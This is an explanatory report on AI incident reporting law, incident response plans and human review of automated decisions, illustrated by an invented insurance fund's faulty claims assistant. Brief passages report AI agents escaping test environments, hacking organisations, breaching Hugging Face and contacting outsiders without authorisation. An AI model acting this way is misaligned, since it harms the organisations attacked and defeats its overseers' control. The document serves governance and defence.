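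Every deadline in the table starts when someone becomes aware of the incident or has reason to believe it happened, so none of them would have shortened the time before detection. An organisation that rarely examines its logs could take two months to notice an event, report it the next day and meet every deadline. The time before detection depends on logging and monitoring. The police's two months include both the time before detection and the time from detection to reporting, so the figure alone doesn't show which was the larger problem.

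A useful report would therefore give all three dates. New York's reporting form must include the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The statute doesn't require the date of detection, and without that date the state can't easily tell a developer that monitors poorly from one that reports slowly.

The tip would almost certainly not have met the harm thresholds in the EU, Californian or New York rules. But it resembles one of the federal agencies' examples of a control incident, in which an agent contacts outsiders without authorisation. A more plausible tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

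### Proposals to report more, and the risk of a flood

GovAI's brief would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI and outsiders investigated the Hugging Face breach, but their work was voluntary and limited in scope, and GovAI says it left important questions unanswered. Article 73 leaves the investigation to the provider, which must cooperate with the authorities but has an interest in a narrow finding.

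GovAI also points out that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers themselves. This is limited evidence of under-reporting, since authorities can keep the reports they receive confidential. The Californian decision on Hugging Face is better evidence, because it shows that a specific, alarming event fell outside a law about dangerous AI.

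GovAI also proposes more reliable attribution, meaning ways to establish whose agent did something. Developers can't report an incident, whatever the deadline, if nobody has connected it to their model. Merken and Scarcella describe outside researchers finding further incidents that allegedly involved OpenAI-linked agents.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a post for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) respond to the RAISE Act by arguing for a wider reporting duty. The Act covers developers according to the computing power they used in training, which is a poor indicator of how much autonomy an agent has, which tools it can use or where it is deployed. This criterion also leaves out smaller models that have become more capable. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines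 could power a self-spreading computer worm.

Matias and Zhang's best argument concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model may not see what happens afterwards, so a reporting duty on developers alone will miss many incidents. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain, which at the invented fund would mean the model developer, the vendor and the fund.

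The main drawback is volume. Suppose a law treated every wrong draft that a handler caught as a reportable near miss. If the fund's assistant drafted 10,000 decisions a month and handlers corrected 2% of them, the fund would file 2,400 reports a year. Fifty similar organisations would file 120,000. Reading them at half an hour each would occupy nearly forty full-time officials. A report about a dangerous new fault could sit unread among thousands about misread dates.

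This objection is much weaker against GovAI's plan than against a duty that applies to everyone, because there are few frontier developers. But a developer that runs millions of agent tasks could record a great many blocked attempts, so the duty would need a minimum severity. The federal practices include setting severity scores, but list the scoring method as future work.

Definitions are a further difficulty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Matias and Zhang warn that transparency will be unreliable without standards for reporting incidents and analysing the reports. If two hospitals describe the same fault differently, a regulator may not recognise the match.

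A graded duty would avoid most of the excess reports. Any provider or deployer would report each case of grave harm separately and quickly. Frontier developers, and organisations running highly autonomous agents, would also report each serious near miss. Ordinary deployers would send their vendor and the regulator periodic counts of errors by type, with a few full examples. The fund would then report its 2,400 corrected drafts in four quarterly tables, where a sudden rise in refusals based on half-read letters would be easier to see than in separate forms.

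### Forty refusals and one hospital admission

Suppose the failure at the invented fund happens in 2028, when the high-risk rules apply. The vendor has replaced the assistant's model since the rules took effect. That counts as a significant design change, so the old system's grace period no longer applies. This time, handlers approve the faulty drafts.

| Date in 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–24 March | The fund wrongly refuses 40 treatments because the assistant ignored the later pages of doctors' letters |
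| 10 April | One of the 40 patients goes into hospital with a complication that the treatment would probably have prevented |
| 18 April | A hospital doctor complains, and the fund finds the error in that patient's log |
| 20 April | A search of the logs finds the other 39 refusals |
| 21 April | The fund tells the vendor |

The hospital admission is probably a serious incident. Article 3(49) doesn't specify how grave harm to health must be, but EU medical device law counts hospitalisation as a serious outcome in clinical studies, which is a sensible guide. The patient might have needed hospital care anyway, but a reasonable likelihood that the assistant's error contributed is enough to require the vendor to report.

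The vendor must report to the national market surveillance authority. If the same corporate group had developed both the assistant and its underlying model, the report would go to the AI Office instead. The report is due by 3 May at the latest if the 15 days run from 18 April, when the fund became aware, or by 6 May if they run from when the vendor did. Because Article 73 doesn't specify when the deployer's awareness is "applicable", the vendor should work to the earlier date. The fund has used three of the 15 days, and may have breached its own duty to inform the vendor immediately.

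If the patient died on 25 April, the 10-day limit would apply. It would expire on 28 April if counted from 18 April, or on 5 May if counted from the death. The later date is two days after the deadline for reporting the original hospital admission, which the legislators can hardly have intended. The safest course is to report on the day of the death, since the law requires an immediate report once the provider suspects a link between the system and the death.

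The other 39 refusals are harder to classify. Wrongly refusing treatment mainly breaches national insurance law, so it doesn't automatically infringe EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The case for reporting them would be stronger if the errors fell mostly on one ethnic group, since EU law bans racial discrimination in social security and healthcare. This could happen if translated letters run to more pages, for example. Even if the 39 refusals don't need a separate report, the vendor should describe them in its report on the hospital admission, because they share its cause and the authority needs to know how many people the fault has affected.

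The model developer might also have to report under the code of practice, within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, but it would probably learn this only if the vendor told it. Neither American law would require a report, even if the developer is Californian and the fund had refused 4,000 treatments, because an assistant that misreads letters has not escaped control, attacked anyone or helped to make a weapon. If the fund had also sent some of the refusals to the wrong addresses, the GDPR would normally give it 72 hours from becoming aware of this personal data breach to notify the data protection authority.

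Suppose the fund found all forty errors on 25 March and paid for the treatments before anyone's health suffered. None of the four sets of rules would require a report unless the refusals infringed fundamental rights. The vendor's other customers might be using the same model to read equally long letters, but they would hear about the fault only if the vendor or the fund chose to tell them.

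## What an incident response plan contains

An incident response plan is a written procedure for detecting, containing, investigating and repairing failures, as well as reporting them. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA offers a useful outline, with ten practices in five stages. The right-hand column applies the outline to the invented fund.

| Stage | Federal practices | What the fund's plan must name |
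|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | The incident lead and a deputy, severity levels, who may suspend the assistant, the fallback service, dates of drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Who watches which signals, and whom complaints staff should call |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Who freezes the logs, the order of shutdown steps, the vendor's emergency contact |
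| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting | The tests required, and who signs off the restart |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly | Contacts at the vendor and the authority, and who tells patients |

The agencies wrote these voluntary practices for training and evaluating highly capable agents. They did so after a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The guidance states only that the practices "may also apply to deployers" of such agents, but in a press release the NSA (2026) urges all organisations that use "super intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced AI, to adopt them. The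 fund's assistant is much less autonomous than the agents the practices were written for, so the fund can use the five stages and skip practices such as watching for unauthorised copies of a model.

The division of work between companies is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until someone clarifies them, the fund's contract has to specify who answers the vendor's phone at night and how quickly the vendor must supply records.

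### Severity levels and the person in charge

The incident lead decides whether an event needs a response and how serious it is. *Security Incident*, a checklist from the incident-software vendor PagerDuty, tells staff who are unsure whether something counts to start the process anyway and let the lead decide. Google's engineering guidance recommends setting the criteria in advance and estimating an attack's potential severity first. Potential severity matters for the fund because the forty wrongful refusals would first appear as one complaint.

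The fund might use four levels:

| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An error may have contributed to serious harm, or the assistant has acted outside its permissions | Suspend within the hour; inform the director |
| 2 | Wrong refusals have reached patients, with no known harm | Suspend drafting for the affected type of claim the same day |
| 3 | Handlers have caught a cluster of similar faulty drafts | Investigate within one working day |
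| 4 | A handler has corrected an isolated mistake | Include it in the monthly count |

### Who may switch the assistant off

An incident response plan should make stopping the system a particular person's job, because people may fail to act if the job is left to everyone. This can happen even with an escalator, where anyone may press the red button, the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. *The Law of Stop* describes how, in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, and the man died ten days later.

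At the fund, the incident lead or any duty manager may suspend the assistant, but only a director may restart it. According to Johnson, under the federal guidance executives should be more involved in both decisions. This makes sense for a restart, which can usually wait a day. Requiring an executive's approval for a suspension would be riskier, because an unnecessary suspension wastes staff time, while a late one could cause a patient to lose their treatment.

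### The fallback service

If the fallback plan is for case handlers to take over, the fund needs enough handlers to do the work. The assistant drafts 10,000 decisions a month, or about 480 per working day. If writing a decision from scratch takes half an hour longer than checking a draft, a full suspension adds 240 hours of work a day, which would occupy thirty full-time staff. If only a tenth of claims have long letters and the fund suspends drafting for those alone, three people could cover the extra work.

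Partial suspension requires the fund to know which claims the fault affects. *AI-IRS*, an incident response document from Japan's AI Safety Institute, warns that organisations that can't see how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than necessary. Organisations also need to build the partial controls beforehand. agent-axiom's *Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems* suggests controls that can disable one capability, withdraw one credential or require a person's approval for a risky action.

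The fund may also lose access to the assistant for reasons outside its control. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. A European insurer relying on Fable 5 would have needed a fallback for nearly three weeks.

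### Detecting failures

The fund might monitor daily refusal rates, how often handlers overrule the assistant, and mismatches between the pages received and the pages that reached the model. Outsiders will notice other failures first, so NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a channel for affected third parties to report incidents. At the fund, this could be a phone number that hospital doctors can use without going through the ordinary appeals process.

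The federal guidance cautions against relying on AI monitors alone. In the fund's case, a second model that received the same ten pages of the fourteen-page letter would probably approve the faulty refusal too. AI monitors are appealing because they are inexpensive, and in October 2026 Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models under test, because people can't read that much data. The fund could test its monitoring by planting a known faulty draft in a test claim each month and timing how long it takes someone to raise the alarm.

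### Stopping quickly without destroying evidence

PagerDuty's checklist tells responders to stop an attack as quickly as possible by any means necessary, including shutting down servers. But shutting down a server can erase whatever the system held in memory. A playbook from AI Investigations, an unsigned practitioners' site, recommends the mildest step that stops the harm:

1. Revoke the agent's access to email, payments and other services. It keeps running, but can no longer act through those accounts.
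2. Disconnect it from the network.
3. Freeze the running program with its memory intact, and copy it.
4. Shut it down only if nothing milder works.

Both approaches are right in some circumstances. If an agent is sending patients' files to strangers and nobody knows which credentials it is using, the fund should cut the power and accept the loss of evidence. In the case of the wrongful refusals, revoking the assistant's access to the claims system stops new drafts within minutes and destroys no evidence. The greater danger is that an engineer at the vendor later overwrites the only copy of the faulty version with a fix. Article 73, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the vendor to inform the authorities before making such a change.

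*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. The processor memory used to produce an answer may last only for one request. The full text that the model received, including retrieved documents, usually disappears with the request unless the system logs it. Stores of reference documents survive, but change as staff update them. The model's weights and training data last longest, but usually only the developer has them. A deployer therefore often lacks the evidence that could best explain the failure.

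### What an investigator can establish

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the effect of access with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses another company's AI agent, which starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate the incident.

| Access to the model | Investigator | Evidence available | What the investigator finds | Confidence |
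|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Model provider | Weights, training data and its own records | Links the steering to poisoned examples in the training data | High |
| Partial | Advice firm | Prompts, logs, retrieved documents and tool calls | A suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the transaction checks ran as configured | Medium |
| None | Regulator | Outputs, timing and the reported version | The agent behaved harmfully in a systematic way, but the cause could lie in the model or its inputs | Low |

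The regulator also learns that the provider has already updated the model, so it can't examine the version that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record linking an observed behaviour to the exact model, settings and retrieved data that produced it. They acknowledge that nobody has tested their overall workflow on a set of real investigations. Even full access may not show what caused the behaviour, since methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models.

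In the invented example, the fund and the vendor have only partial access because the model belongs to a third company, but this may be enough. If the log shows that the vendor's software passed only ten of the fourteen pages to the model, the investigators have found the cause without examining the model itself. If the model received all fourteen pages and overlooked the last four, they can reproduce the error by moving the decisive fact to different pages, but only the developer could look for the reason inside the model. The fund should state in its report which of these it has established.

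### The deployer's duty to suspend and inform

From December 2027, Article 26(5) of the AI Act will make part of the plan compulsory for the fund. According to the European Commission's text, a deployer that has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and must suspend the system's use. These duties apply even if no fault has been proven and no one has been injured.

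A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that if the deployer can't reach the provider, the reporting duties in Article 73 apply to the deployer instead.

Article 26(5) requires suspension of "that system", which, read literally, means the whole assistant, even if the fault affects only claims with long letters. A regulator might accept a partial suspension that removes the risk, but the fund shouldn't assume so without asking. The duty to suspend also refers to use in accordance with the instructions, so if the vendor had warned against letters of more than ten pages and the fund ignored this, the fund could argue that the duty didn't apply. That would be a poor defence for leaving the assistant running. Article 26(5) does not specify what evidence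 would justify a restart.

Article 14 also requires high-risk systems to be designed so that a person can halt them "in a safe state". To halt a claims assistant safely, the fund should keep pending requests from expiring, hold unsent refusals, including those already in the print queue, and pass urgent claims to a handler.

### Who can order a system to stop

The fund can suspend its own use, but only the vendor, the model developer, a market surveillance authority or a court could stop the vendor's other customers from using the same version. A hospital doctor who notices the fault first can only try to persuade one of them to act.

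*The Law of Stop* examined 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, to see how often anyone stops a harmful system. In 972 of them (80%), nothing interrupted the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. The others came from institutions, such as a company withdrawing its product or an agency issuing an order.

Of the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped, 340 could have been stopped with existing means. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority was missing. The paper classed 506 of these gaps as legal and 126 as technical. For agents acting with little supervision, however, 30 of the 35 gaps were technical.

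These figures are rough. Two language models did the initial coding and agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of cases. The paper also counted deepfakes spread through online platforms as legal gaps, which raised the legal share. And the database probably misses many failures that someone stopped quietly. Still, the 340 unused stops are a good reason to decide before an incident who will act. Legislation helps little here. In a survey of forty AI governance instruments, the paper found only seven with binding requirements on stopping, and none that fully covered coordination, preservation of evidence and the conditions for restarting.

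### The forty refusals, hour by hour

In the earlier version of the invented case, the fund told the vendor three days after the hospital doctor's complaint of 18 April 2028. With a rehearsed plan, the same complaint might lead to this:

| Time | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 18 April, 09:00 | **First complaint.** The doctor reports that a patient whose treatment the fund refused is now in hospital. The complaints desk sees that the assistant drafted the refusal | Complaints desk |
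| 09:30 | **Severity call.** The log shows that only 10 of the letter's 14 pages reached the model. The incident is level 1 | Incident lead |
| 09:40 | **Suspension.** The fund revokes the assistant's access to the claims system and holds unsent refusals. Handlers take over, starting with urgent claims | Incident lead |
| 09:50 | **Notice to the vendor, then to the authority** | Legal officer |
| 10:15 | **Log freeze.** The fund stops scheduled deletion, copies the logs and asks the vendor and model developer to preserve the version that ran | Records officer |
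| 13:00–17:00 | **Review of past cases.** A search for mismatched page counts, going back to the day this version went live, finds the other 39 refusals | Data team |
| 17:00–20:00 | Doctors read all 40 files and phone the patients whose health may be getting worse | Medical director |
| Wednesday 19 April | **Notices to patients.** The fund reverses the refusals and writes to all 40 | Head of claims |
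| 20–26 April | **Repair.** The vendor reproduces the fault on a copy, tells the authority what it plans to change, and repairs it | Vendor |
| 27 April–3 May | **Retest.** The fund reruns the 40 claims and 300 others with long letters, chosen at random | Fund and vendor |
| 4 May | **Restart** for claims with short letters only | Director |

The incident lead suspends the assistant forty minutes after the complaint, before anyone has shown that the missing pages caused the patient's illness. If the suspicion is wrong, a day's suspension will have taken about 240 hours of work, which is a reasonable effort to avoid further wrongful refusals. After several weeks, a growing backlog could itself delay treatment, so the fund would need to ask the authority and then consider a partial restart.

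The 300 random claims are a fresh sample, but even if all of them pass, the failure rate for long letters could still be about 1%. The director may reasonably decide that this isn't good enough for refusals of treatment, which is why claims with long letters stay with handlers on 4 May. They could return to the assistant later, with a handler required to read the whole letter before signing.

Whoever freezes the logs also has to record when people learned of the failure. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has fields for the date of the incident, the date and time it was detected, and the date the manufacturer became aware that it was reportable. If the fund noted only the day of the complaint, the vendor might have to reconstruct the rest from emails.

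### Whether plans and drills shorten recovery

No study seems to measure whether an incident response plan helps organisations recover faster from AI failures. Evidence is also limited in cybersecurity, which has older plans and more incidents. In a 2025 advisory on a breach at a US government agency, CISA drew lessons from three failures: the agency had not promptly fixed known vulnerabilities, had not tested or exercised its response plan, and had not continuously reviewed its security alerts. Any of these could have made the breach worse, and one case isn't enough to separate their effects.

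SANS, which sells security training, cites IBM's 2025 report on data breaches, in which employee training was associated with savings of $192,000, about 4% of the average breach cost of $4.44 million. The figure measures cost rather than recovery time, and covers training in general rather than drills. Organisations that train their staff may also have better security for other reasons.

The stronger argument for drills is that they can expose faults with little effort. A drill might reveal that the only person who can revoke the assistant's access is on holiday, or that the vendor's emergency number leads to a sales office. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, describes a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. A role-play wouldn't show whether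 the revocation command works, so the fund should also suspend a test copy of the assistant twice a year. If it records the time from complaint to suspension in each drill and each real incident, it will at least have evidence about its own plan.

### Notice to the people and firms harmed

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* (Parnes, 2026), a TechRadar opinion piece, argues that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly unfair, because the guidance includes a practice on coordinating with affected parties and recommends a channel for their reports. But the practices are voluntary, so a victim can't insist on either. A reporting channel is also useless to a victim who doesn't know whose agent caused the damage. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July 2026 intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents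 only four days later.

The AI Act has a similar gap. Article 26(5) requires the fund to inform the vendor and the authorities, but not the patients. Data protection law can require notice to individuals after a serious personal data breach, but a wrongful refusal isn't normally one. Some cybersecurity rules go further. A control published by ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence agency, calls for timely reports to customers and the public even when an incident involves no customer data.

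Notice is particularly important for the 39 patients who didn't complain, since some may have accepted the refusal as a medical judgement. The fund's letter should explain in plain words that its AI assistant missed part of the doctor's evidence, that the fund has reversed the decision, and how to get treatment quickly. It should give the claim number and the name of someone who can answer questions. It should also tell patients who paid for the treatment themselves how to get their money back, and those whose health worsened how to claim compensation.

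The vendor's other customers need a warning too. The fund doesn't know who they are, so its contract should require the vendor to alert them within a day of confirming a fault that could affect them. The warning should include the search that found the other 39 refusals, so each customer can run it on its own logs.

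## When a person must review an AI system's decision

In the invented case, a case handler reviewed and signed each of the forty wrongful refusals, but nobody noticed the missing pages. Escalation protects patients only if the person who receives the case can spot the error and has the time and power to correct it. A rule that requires only "human review" does not guarantee any of these conditions.

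### The parts of an escalation rule

An escalation rule for consequential decisions has seven parts. The fund might fill them in like this:

| Part | The fund's rule | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every draft refusal, and every claim with mismatched page counts | The wrongful refusal never reaches a person |
| Route | Medical refusals go to a doctors' queue, urgent ones first | An urgent claim waits behind routine ones |
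| Reviewer | A handler for formal grounds, such as lapsed membership; a doctor for medical grounds | The reviewer can't judge the evidence |
| Information shown | The whole letter and the coverage rule first, the assistant's draft afterwards | The reviewer reads a summary that repeats the assistant's omission |
| Authority | The reviewer can approve treatment without asking a manager | Agreeing with the draft is always less trouble |
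| Time limit | One day for urgent claims, five working days for others | Delay has the same effect as a refusal |
| Written record | The reviewer's own reasons, tied to the file | Nobody can tell whether a review took place |

The fund also needs a rule for refusals that nobody reviews within the five-day limit. If its software sent them out automatically, claimants would receive unreviewed refusals whenever a backlog built up. Overdue claims should go to a supervisor instead, and the refusals should stay unsent.

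Many organisations would call a review "documented" if the log contained a handler's name and the time of a click. That entry proves approval, as with an agent's logged permissions, but an outsider can't check the review from it. A court-appointed doctor would need to know:

- what triggered the review, and which version of the draft the reviewer saw;
- who the reviewer was and what qualified them to decide;
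- which documents were available, and which of them the reviewer opened;
- when the review started and ended;
- the decision, with reasons in the reviewer's own words that cite particular evidence;
- any change to the draft, and the result of any later appeal.

The reasons are the most important item. A reviewer could write "I have reviewed the file and agree" about any claim, but "The letter on page 12 reports failed physiotherapy, but the rule requires six months of it and the patient had two" lets the outsider check both the fact and the rule. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* points out that Article 86 of the AI Act gives people subject to high-risk systems a right to a meaningful explanation from the deployer. The fund will therefore need reasons of this quality anyway once the high-risk rules apply.

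### Which cases should reach a reviewer

Every trigger has a blind spot:

| Trigger | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every adverse decision | Refusals, whatever caused them | Wrongful approvals, and patients who never claim because the assistant told them they weren't covered |
| Low model confidence | Unclear or unusual claims | Confident mistakes |
| Protected group or interest | Claims that involve, for example, a child or a disability | Anyone whose file doesn't record the relevant fact |
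| Disagreement between systems | Errors that only one system makes | Errors that both systems make |
| Request by the affected person | Facts that only the patient knows | People who are too ill to object, or who believe the refusal |

Sending low-confidence decisions to a person would not have caught the forty refusals. The model received ten legible pages with no sign that others existed, so nothing in its input would have lowered its confidence. A second system would probably have missed the error for the same reason. Even models from different companies share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one public leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

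Reviewing decisions only on request saves work, but few people ask. The health policy organisation KFF reported in 2025 that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers on the US federal marketplace denied in 2023. The insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the other denials may have been wrong less often, but they made up more than 99% of the total.

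A trigger based on group membership is also legally difficult, because the fund may not hold data on ethnicity or religion and would need a strong justification for collecting them. Interests such as urgent treatment or the care of a child are easier to use because they appear in the claim itself. The fund could sensibly review every refusal and every case where a claimant requests review, plus a random sample of approvals to find claims that were wrongly approved. Conversations that suggest a person is in danger need a separate, much faster route.

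### What Articles 14 and 26(2) require

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it in use. It does not require a person to approve each decision. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

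The rule closest to compulsory review of each case covers remote biometric identification, but not refusals of medical treatment. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26(2) requires the fund, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. Time to read the file is arguably part of that support, but the Act sets no minimum, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Both articles apply to uses like the fund's from 2 December 2027. A more general duty on staff training already applies, though the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened it. Organisations must now take measures to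 support their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal implications of this requirement. The provider must enable this awareness, but many causes of the bias, such as a heavy caseload, arise in the deployer's workplace. They also question whether requiring awareness is enough. A claims handler who understands automation bias may still have too many claims to check each one properly.

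Such a requirement is hard for an authority to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites effective human oversight as a key example of a duty that traditional compliance tests can't easily address. An inspector can confirm that the fund ran a training course, but attendance doesn't show that anyone who took it would notice four missing pages.

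### Article 22 and the credit score ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, already in force, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in a case about credit scores made it less safe for an organisation to rely on an employee signing each decision to avoid this rule.

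A lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held. It gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the lender hadn't calculated the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain it. The CJEU also called Article 22 of the GDPR a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they have never invoked it.

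There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Each requires safeguards, including at least the right to have a person intervene, to state one's own view and to challenge the decision. Decisions based on health data also need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

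The ruling doesn't automatically cover the fund, which is responsible for both the draft and the final decision, whereas SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations. But if handlers signed almost every draft unread, a patient's lawyer could argue that the draft was the real decision. The outcome would depend on how the handlers worked in practice. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges relied on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A high rate of agreement alone wouldn't prove that the draft was the real decision, because the drafts might be good. The fund would want evidence that its handlers could have disagreed and sometimes did.

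The EU is revising the GDPR, but Article 22 still stands as written. The European Commission proposed to replace the right it grants with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from May, restored the wording about a right. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regrets that the draft moved a useful clarification into the explanatory recitals, namely that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but that talks could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own. The contract point would matter little to the fund, which decides claims under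 public law.

### California's rule for medical refusals

California's SB 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, is much more specific than either European law. It covers health plans and health insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software must not base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

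The law therefore specifies when a person must review a decision, who that person must be and what information must be considered, all of which the AI Act largely leaves open. It restricts only decisions against the patient, so an insurer can still let software approve treatment. If the invented fund were a Californian insurer, its case handlers could not have signed the forty refusals, because they are not clinicians.

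However, SB 1120 doesn't set a minimum time for each review. A physician who signs a draft without reading the letter breaks the law, but no one can tell that from the signature. In 2023, before the law existed, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of a system that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and tests. Cigna disputed the account.

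### Whether reviewers catch errors

In several experiments, researchers have given professionals faulty advice from an AI system and counted how often they accepted it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received the model's ordinary advice, while the other received advice with errors inserted in three of the six cases. The group with ordinary advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with faulty advice scored 73.3%. The study is small and used written cases, but it is directly relevant to Article 14 because these doctors had more training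 in AI than most case handlers will get.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from following an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of images correctly, and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%.

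Reviewers can also adopt a system's biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. With no recommendations or unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations were strongly biased, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters, who might have behaved differently.

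Other results are more encouraging. In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*) found that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This suggests that people may defer too much to advice in general, in which case a junior colleague's draft would be risky too.

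The best evidence for human review comes from the workplace. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect used a tool that scored each family's risk, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even where overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. Unlike participants in most experiments, the staff had their own information from the call and the family's records.

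That difference probably explains much of the conflict between the studies. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where people alone did better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI alone did better. The fund's doctors should therefore add most where they can see evidence that the assistant didn't use, such as page twelve.

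The order in which reviewers see information may also matter. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by asking them to give their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did, but people liked them less. The fund's rule that doctors read the letter before the draft applies the same idea, and some doctors will complain about it.

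### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a legal scholar and social scientist, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that human oversight rules can do harm even when everyone follows them. He examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. Because the policies assume otherwise, an agency can justify using a flawed or controversial system by pointing to the person who checks it. If something then goes wrong, the blame may fall on that person, who had little chance of preventing it. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people treat oversight as a panacea.

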